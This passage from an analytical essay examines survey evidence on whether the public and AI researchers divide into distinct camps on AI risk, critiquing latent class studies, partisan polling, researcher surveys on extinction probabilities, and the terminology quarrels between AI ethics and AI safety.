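Now suppose there are no classes. Each person has their own probability of answering yes, and these are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of this population would answer yes to all three questions, a quarter to two, a quarter to one and a quarter to none. Two equal classes with probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21 would give exactly the same result. So these three questions could never show whether the population had two classes or none, however many people took the survey.

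A longer questionnaire would rule out two classes, but researchers could then add more. With nine yes-or-no questions of this kind, five classes would match the smooth scale exactly. Clothes shops similarly sell shirts in small, medium and large. These sizes are useful, and different shops may choose much the same ones, even though customers' bodies vary continuously rather than falling into three groups.

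### Four levels of American worry

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied latent class analysis to the answers of 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Six questions covered how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. Three more covered whether people felt more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. None of the questions was about extinction, so the study can't show how many Americans are doomers.

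The three researchers chose a model with four classes, listed here from least to most worried:

| Class | Share | Usual answer to the six questions about concern | Other views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, with about half "not at all" or "not too" concerned | 44% more excited than concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust AI with important decisions |
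| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% distrust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% distrust AI with important decisions |

The usual answers closely follow the options on the questionnaire, although the names suggest four outlooks. "Ambivalent" is also an odd name for the class that is least worried and most excited.

Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes are "qualitatively distinct" rather than points on a single scale. Their best evidence comes from a question about whether AI or people drive better. Two other classes worried more about AI, but Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers most, averaging 2.64 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.42 for Extreme Alarm. The difference is small but probably too large to be due to chance.

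They explain this by saying that Moderate Skeptics had the second-highest distrust of AI. That contradicts their own figures, in which Concerned Pragmatists distrusted it considerably more. The driving result is therefore an unexplained exception to the simple ordering.

The choice of four classes is also less secure than it looks. To compare models, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as a model fits better and rises as it becomes more complicated:

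BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + p × ln(n)

The log-likelihood measures fit, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. Each extra class added 31 quantities and so a penalty of 31 × ln(5,255), or about 266 points. Even with this penalty, the BIC kept falling from one class (114,064) to seven (97,584), the most they tried. They chose four because the improvement slowed after that and the five-class model had one class with only 1.5% of the sample. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a manageable number, but they don't show that Americans fall into four distinct groups.

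The assumption of local independence failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Within a class, people who worried more about one thing still tended to worry more about another. This pattern would arise if each class were a slice of a continuous scale, because people near the top of a slice would worry more about everything than people near the bottom.

Rafe and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to questions that share an answer format. They describe two blocks, one of the six questions about concern and one of the other three. But the first block contains only 15 pairs of questions and the second only 3, so at least 8 of the 26 failures must involve one question from each block, which a shared format can't explain.

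The four classes reappeared when the researchers left out any one question, and they looked similar among Republicans and Democrats. The classes are therefore repeatable, but dividing a continuous scale into four groups could give equally repeatable results. A more direct test would fit a continuous scale to the same answers and see whether it fit better, but the study compared only models with different numbers of classes. On this evidence, the classes look more like degrees of worry than distinct kinds of people.

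It would also be hard to guess a person's class from their background. Age, sex, race, education, income, party and a few other traits together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means the traits don't help predict class at all. Still, men had about twice the odds that women had of being in the least worried class instead of among the Concerned Pragmatists. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in Extreme Alarm, and Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats.

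### Five segments and Six Americas

The model for this kind of research is a study of opinion on climate change, in which the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication divided the public in 2009 into "Six Americas": the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. Government agencies, science educators and media organisations have used the groups to decide how to talk to different audiences. For example, a campaigner might suggest actions to the Alarmed and explain to the Disengaged why they should care about climate change.

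The groups can be useful without being natural kinds. Lee, Myers and Goldberg reported that the Alarmed fell from 33% of Americans in September 2021 to 26% in December 2022. It seems more likely that people near a boundary shifted slightly and crossed it than that 7% of the country changed their outlook in 15 months.

The Six Americas also differ in more than how worried they are. One underlying dimension is whether people accept climate science, and another is how much they have thought about the subject. The Alarmed and the Dismissive are at opposite ends of the first but close together on the second, since both are sure of their opinions.

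An earlier study of AI also went beyond worry by covering benefits as well as risks. *Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) applied latent class analysis to a 2020 survey of 2,700 American adults and found five segments. The largest was the "negative" (33.3%), who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The "ambivalent" (28.5%) saw large risks and large benefits, and the "tepid" (24.0%) saw slightly more benefit than risk. The "ambiguous" (7.5%) thought both were moderate, and the "indifferent" (6.6%) thought both were small.

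A single scale from opposing AI to favouring it would place ambivalent and indifferent people close together in the middle, although the ambivalent expect AI to change a great deal and the indifferent expect it to change very little. These segments therefore capture a difference that four levels of worry leave out. People could still vary continuously along two dimensions, with most of them near a border between segments.

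The two studies are hard to combine. Rafe and colleagues suggest that their Moderate Skeptics and Extreme Alarm classes would both fall within the "negative" segment. But they didn't ask about benefits, so some people in Extreme Alarm may also expect AI to do a lot of good, which would make them ambivalent in Bao and colleagues' sense.

Mixed feelings were still common five years later. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. It found that 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Since the two figures add up to 121.2%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

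### Values as scales

Researchers can also study opinion by scoring each person on several continuous scales. Much of this work draws on the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. They argued that people's ideas about how society should work affect which dangers they take seriously. For example, someone who dislikes government interference may play down a danger if the obvious remedy is regulation, and someone who dislikes inequality may be quicker to see danger in a technology that makes a few companies rich.

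Rafe and colleagues think their results support the theory. Members of Extreme Alarm were also the most worried about speeding, drunk driving and four other road hazards, which suggests that a general outlook affects both sets of opinions. But the study didn't measure anyone's ideas about society. Naturally anxious people, or people who tend to choose the strongest answer on a questionnaire, would produce the same pattern.

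O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, did measure values. In May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and scored each on individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology. They then used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how people's values and background affect the benefits they expect from AI, and how all three affect what they want done with it.

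The full model accounted for 47% of the variation in support for using AI, 24% for managing it carefully and 20% for government regulation. When the researchers removed the effects of values, the figures fell to 46%, 9% and 8%. Values therefore explained much more of the variation in people's views on governing AI than in their support for using it. Part of the model's success was to be expected, because the questions about technology included statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", which is already close to an opinion about AI.

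Two of the results do not fit the usual camps well. Egalitarians tended to be more favourable to AI, although earlier research had found them less favourable to many other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Activists who care about equality were warning at the time that such systems discriminate, but the warning had apparently not reached much of the public. Older and more conservative people were warier of AI than others but less keen on government regulation, so people can worry about AI without being governance advocates.

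The choice of scales, like the choice of camps, affects what researchers can find. If researchers use questions about AI to form groups, the groups will naturally differ in their views of AI. The latent class studies didn't guard against this, but Flanders and Nungsari (2026) did in *Conditional Values*. They sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven profiles by values and social position, and only then looked at whether these people thought AI was good or bad for humanity.

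The profiles hardly differed in their views of AI, and the paper concludes that none of them is an AI camp. Among people with an opinion, 49.1% of religious social traditionalists, the least favourable group, thought AI was good for humanity. The most favourable group, secular people with liberal views on private life, was at 62.2%, but three religious groups were within two percentage points of it. Profile accounted for only 0.70% of the variation in people's answers.

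The exact profiles depended a good deal on technical choices, but other versions explained at most about 1% of the variation. The best predictor of a favourable view was the belief that science and technology make the world better.

These results are strong evidence that the public's views of AI don't follow from broad differences in values. They are weaker evidence against camps based on opinions about AI itself, because people with very different values could still agree about the technology. The survey also had only one question about whether AI is good or bad, so it can't separate people who fear extinction from people who fear unemployment. More than a tenth of respondents said they had never heard of AI.

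Flanders and Nungsari link their findings to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that politicians and activists tend to hold opinions that go together, while most other people's opinions are much more loosely connected. Manifestos and podcasts come mainly from the first group, so they may make the public look more divided into camps than it is.

### Can people worry about bias and extinction together?

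In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 4,890 American adults about three positions that closely match familiar camps. The risk position was that advanced AI could become a serious danger to humanity and that research, regulation or pauses are needed. The ethics position was that biased algorithms and loss of privacy should get more attention than speculative harms. The acceleration position was that developers should advance AI's abilities as quickly as possible to get the benefits.

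Jamie E and David_Moss (2024), in *Pulse 2024*, report that people who agreed with the ethics position also tended to agree with the risk position, whereas activists tend to divide between the two. The correlation was 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement with acceleration correlated negatively with agreement with the risk position (−0.34) and the ethics position (−0.18). *Pulse 2024* estimates that about 73% of Americans agree more with the risk and ethics positions than with acceleration.

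Many people probably heard the risk and ethics statements as two warnings about AI and agreed with both, without paying much attention to the words that ranked one above the other. They may not have a firm view about which harms should come first, although that question is central to the argument between present-harm critics and people who fear extinction. Some people's habit of agreeing with almost any survey statement could also make the two positions look more compatible than they are. But this explanation is less likely, because the habit would also make both positions correlate positively with acceleration, and both correlated negatively.

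Even with a correlation of 0.49, many people agree with one position and not the other. The survey can't show whether they would change their answers if they had to divide a fixed budget between the two problems.

It does show how much survey results depend on the question. Only 14% of respondents said they worried about AI "a lot" or "nearly all the time", and 60% said they worried only a little or not at all. Yet the Pew survey from the same summer produced a class called Extreme Alarm that contained 29% of the public. A person can be extremely concerned about impersonation when an interviewer mentions it and then not think about it again for weeks. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results in this field depend heavily on question wording.

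### Are the parties creating camps?

Even if the public doesn't fall into camps on its own, political parties could create them through sorting, in which opinions on separate questions become bundled into opposed group identities. This has happened with climate change in the United States, but for some years AI looked very different. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, but their political ideology predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of the other two groups.

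In Pew Research Center's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). That gap had closed by June 2025, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Eom and colleagues also found almost no difference between the parties that October. Age made more difference in their survey, where 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI highly risky for society, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over.

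Two polls from September 2026 show that Democrats are much more concerned about AI than Republicans. One is by YouGov (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), and the other is an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The gap is still much smaller than the partisan gap over climate policy (Pew's latest figures are in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026).

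| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is highly risky for society | 48.7% | 47.0% | 1.7 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
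| Insurance Journal, March 2026 | The government should do more about climate change | 87% | 31% | 56 |

Because the questions differ, the table doesn't measure exactly how far the parties have moved apart. Respondents who say AI is "developing too quickly", for instance, may partly be judging President Trump's policies. But other polls suggest that the change is real. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, and that Democrats have since come to view them much less favourably and Republicans more favourably. The newspaper links this to the arrival of an administration that favours AI and deregulation.

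Some of the change may have more to do with the government than with AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that in February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. People generally have less confidence in a government run by the other party, so this reversal could have happened without anyone changing their mind about AI.

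Overall concern has barely changed, while the parties have moved further apart. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% had a favourable view of AI and 45% an unfavourable one in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Some of that change may be sampling error, but a swing this large in a month suggests that many people don't yet have a settled view.

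Sorting would also require opinions on different AI questions to line up with party, and so far only some do. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, which divided the parties long before AI became an issue. Most Democrats and more than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

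Neither party has won the public's trust on AI, either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small advantage, while Navigator Research found a small one for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, but 39% said neither party would do a good job.

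## Do AI researchers fall into camps?

If Converse was right that opinions go together most among people who follow a subject closely, camps should be easier to find among AI researchers than among the public. One small survey reports two opposed worldviews, but larger surveys suggest that many researchers hold views from both sides and that the size of each camp depends heavily on the question asked.

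### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the invitations went to people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

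Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

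| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
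| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field inferred the two viewpoints from correlations between answers, linking any two that had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. That is a low bar, since at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Field also didn't test how many groups there were, for example with latent class analysis. The links show which answers go together, but they don't show that people divide into two groups, because the same links would appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two viewpoints or if most of them were in the middle.

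Many AI researchers seem to be in the middle. The 43% who thought catastrophic risks were overstated and the 77% who thought researchers should be concerned about them add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both if the same people answered both questions. Someone can consistently think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves serious research and that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% expected AI to remain a tool without goals and still thought researchers should be concerned.

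The safety researchers stand out much more than the two viewpoints do. They firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, while academics and industry researchers were close to each other and to the midpoint of the scale. But the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine averages match a whole number divided by seven (33/7 ≈ 4.71, for example). A group that small, mostly from one fellowship, can't reliably show what safety researchers think.

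### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field also asked how well people knew some terms from AI safety research. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that predicts AI will protect itself, or had heard only the name. 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it at all. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

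The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some other contrasts look larger. For example, 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about the danger. A person's job could produce both, because safety researchers learn these terms at work and may have chosen the work because they were worried. Field could have tested this by checking whether the correlation remained without the safety researchers, but reports no such test. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although far fewer were familiar with the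 term for the argument that they would.

The safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning methods. A sceptic could equally argue that alarm comes from unfamiliarity with how AI works, but a correlation doesn't establish either explanation.

Field's own experiment tested this more directly. Each respondent read one of four short texts chosen at random, then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading also does little to remedy unfamiliarity. However, the sceptics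 in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and hardly changed their minds.

A much larger survey also gives the explanation little support. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ* that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Thinking about these effects isn't the same as knowing the safety literature, but if unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, we would expect a bigger difference between the two groups.

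### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed 4,260 responses to a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand.

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6% of answers), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry mainly about how people will use it.

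The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the answers. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%, which would make the combined category the most common worry on the list. That is an upper limit, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories, and someone who worries about control may not be thinking of extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3.4% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

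Combining categories also increases the share of answers that name other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Most researchers named something other than losing control of AI, however one groups the answers.

The survey also partly supports the idea that accelerationists and people who fear extinction both believe in powerful AI. About half the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Researchers who rejected inevitability worried more about hype (10% against 2%). These differences are real but small, and a large majority in both groups named some other worry.

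Researchers' employers made only a modest difference to their views. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but they were also more likely to name hype as their own main worry (7% against 4%). Among industry researchers, 43% said AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images, compared with 47% of academics.

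### Why a probability gives a different picture

Taken alone, the London survey could make fear of extinction look confined to a tiny camp, while Grace's could make it look mainstream. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which presents Grace's 2023 results, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

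Both surveys could be right about the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI is certain to make fraud easier and has a 5% chance of causing extinction. Asked what worries them most, 97 might say fraud, because it is already happening, and three might say extinction. A journalist could accurately report that 3% worry most about extinction, which suggests a small camp of doomers, or that all of them see a 5% chance of it, which suggests a consensus.

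A "greatest worry" question forces a choice, so it is useful for learning people's priorities, but it can't show how seriously they take their second or third worry. A probability question can show that, but not how often they think about the risk or what they would give up to reduce it.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that nobody can know the probabilities Grace's survey asks for, and that the survey treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. They also say that its framing hides the variety of researchers' concerns, and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

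Grace replies that researchers' guesses matter even if they are poor forecasts. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which others used to deny. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone states it as a number. In response to the criticism that the survey's focus was narrow, Grace points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

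These are good reasons for asking the question, but they don't make 5% a reliable estimate of the danger. Grace agrees that the answers are rough and admits it isn't clear what respondents mean by an outcome like extinction. Some wrote about other disasters in their comments. If many were thinking of permanent disempowerment, a headline about a "5% risk of extinction" would misrepresent them.

People may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. In an earlier study that Grace discusses, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace says that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1%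 than 5%. That is plausible, but researchers should test such a large effect again before anyone treats 5% as a settled belief.

The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, but the team used only 4,260 responses. Grace's own survey had a response rate of 15%, and her invitation described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people because they feared extinction. Her sample is probably somewhat more representative, though most of the people she invited didn't respond either.

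The wording of a survey question can change whether a researcher seems to belong to the camp that expects superhuman AI soon. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

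Survey reports can also misstate what respondents believe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. It first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after a critic objected. A person could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid.

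### Hope and fear together

Grace's survey gives better evidence about camps when each respondent's answers are read together. In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33), still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. Grace (2024) concludes in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

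A 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard supports this. They asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits and sorted them with latent profile analysis, a relative of latent class analysis that works with scores. They also compared the scientists with members of the public. O’Donovan and colleagues give the results:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
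| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists fits neither the accelerationist nor the alarmist camp. As with the public, the profiles could be divisions of continuous scales rather than distinct groups, so the exact shares matter less than how many scientists see both large risks and large benefits.

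### Where experts and the public differ

Scientists in Bao's study were almost five times as likely as the public to be positive about AI, but O'Donovan and colleagues found that the two groups differ mainly over its benefits. In their survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI would have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

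The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent and cybercrime as their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, but British researchers' views didn't differ much from those of researchers elsewhere.

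This makes it hard to describe the gap as calm experts versus a frightened public. People who work on AI may expect more benefits because they see what it can do, or because people who expect benefits are more likely to choose the work. Either explanation could be true even if they see as many dangers as the public does.

The gap over extinction is harder to measure. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event. Researchers in Grace's 2023 survey averaged 16.2% on a similar question. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The organisers had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question. Any of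 these could explain part of the difference.

In a poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll didn't use numbers, so it doesn't show that Americans are more worried than researchers. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction might well call that moderate, or even high.

### Experts who rank the risks

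In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, including those that worry rival camps. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

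The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. The five risks they rated most severe included dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), which worry people who fear losing control of AI. They also included the concentration of power (18.0%) and false information (12.8%), which worry many present-harm critics. All five had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

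"Catastrophe" was defined much more broadly here than in Grace's survey, and could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. A $100 billion loss would be serious but far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. An expert could accept both sets of figures but would sound like a doomer only in a headline about the first.

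The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular had only about twice the support expected by chance. No two or three risks dominated, although one would expect them to if most experts belonged to one of a few camps, each with a shared priority.

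The choices also didn't always match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone could choose concerns from the full list. For the same reason, the severity ratings can't show whether the same experts feared both misaligned AI and biased AI.

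On severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Their typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", but their views on the worst outcomes varied widely, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, where there is little history to go on. The disagreement that remained is probably genuine, since the Delphi method gives people a chance to clear up misunderstandings. It looks more like a range of estimates than a split between people who see a danger and people who don't.

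MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff from government AI safety institutes, banks and universities among the participants, so the panel is better evidence about specialists in AI risk than about people who build AI. People who study AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than other AI researchers, and those who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried still.

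### Newer evidence

Most of these surveys predate the biggest recent advances in AI, and all but the newest predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

| Source | When people answered | Who answered | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Probabilities and dates |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Worries, benefits and responsibility |
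| Field | 2024 or 2025 | 111 researchers, students and engineers | Agreement with nine statements |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | By October 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | Risks and benefits |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Severity of 24 risks |
| Sandle | Reported in November 2026 | AI researchers | Slowing or stopping development |

O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but their respondents had answered 20 months earlier, and researchers' views can change considerably in that time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

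Grace's team repeated its survey in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Scott Alexander says over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar, which is at the top of the range from the year before or slightly above it. Concern may have grown, but a difference in wording could produce a change of that size.

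Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 suggest a possible new division between academics and researchers at the leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The London survey found few differences by employer, but only 23% of its respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and its industry group wasn't limited to the companies building the most advanced systems. The division still needs to be tested with a larger sample.

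*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the latest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a small camp of doomers wants a slowdown. But researchers could support one because of unemployment, cyberattacks or extinction, so the result doesn't show that most of them agree on what is wrong with AI.

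## How camp labels lead people to talk past each other

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently begun a year of AI safety work at OpenAI, admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks Aaronson overstated the hostility, though by less than one might wish. The quarrel puzzles outsiders because both groups want to stop AI from harming people. They do have real differences, but they also use the same words in different senses, answer different questions, dismiss claims because of who makes them, and assume that attention to one danger must take attention from another.

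### One word, two meanings

Bristow and colleagues point out that people who worry about losing control of AI use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while people who study bias and discrimination often use "existential" for threats to individuals or communities. When someone in the first group says that biased policing isn't an existential risk, they mean only that it won't end humanity, but a man whose brother is in prison because of a faulty face match may take this to mean that his brother's life doesn't count.

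"Safety" causes similar trouble, and so do the names of the two fields. "AI ethics" seems to imply that the other side has no ethics, although longtermism is a position in moral philosophy. "Alignment" can make an injustice sound like a technical fault. Someone turned down for a job by a biased program would hardly call the software "misaligned". Even "risk" is ambiguous. A speaker who calls extinction "not a serious risk" may mean that it is unlikely, but a listener may think the speaker doesn't mind.

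Camp labels can also make people seem to hold views they don't. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) observes that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. He writes that nobody calls supporters of rules for power companies "electricity doomers". Someone labelled a doomer who wants a testing requirement may first have to explain that she doesn't expect everyone to die.

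Speakers can fix this kind of misunderstanding by saying what they mean, but that won't end every argument. In the study of Lex Fridman's podcast, only 25.7% of opposed conclusions about AI companionship contradicted each other, compared with 82.0% of those about extinction.

### The Munk debate

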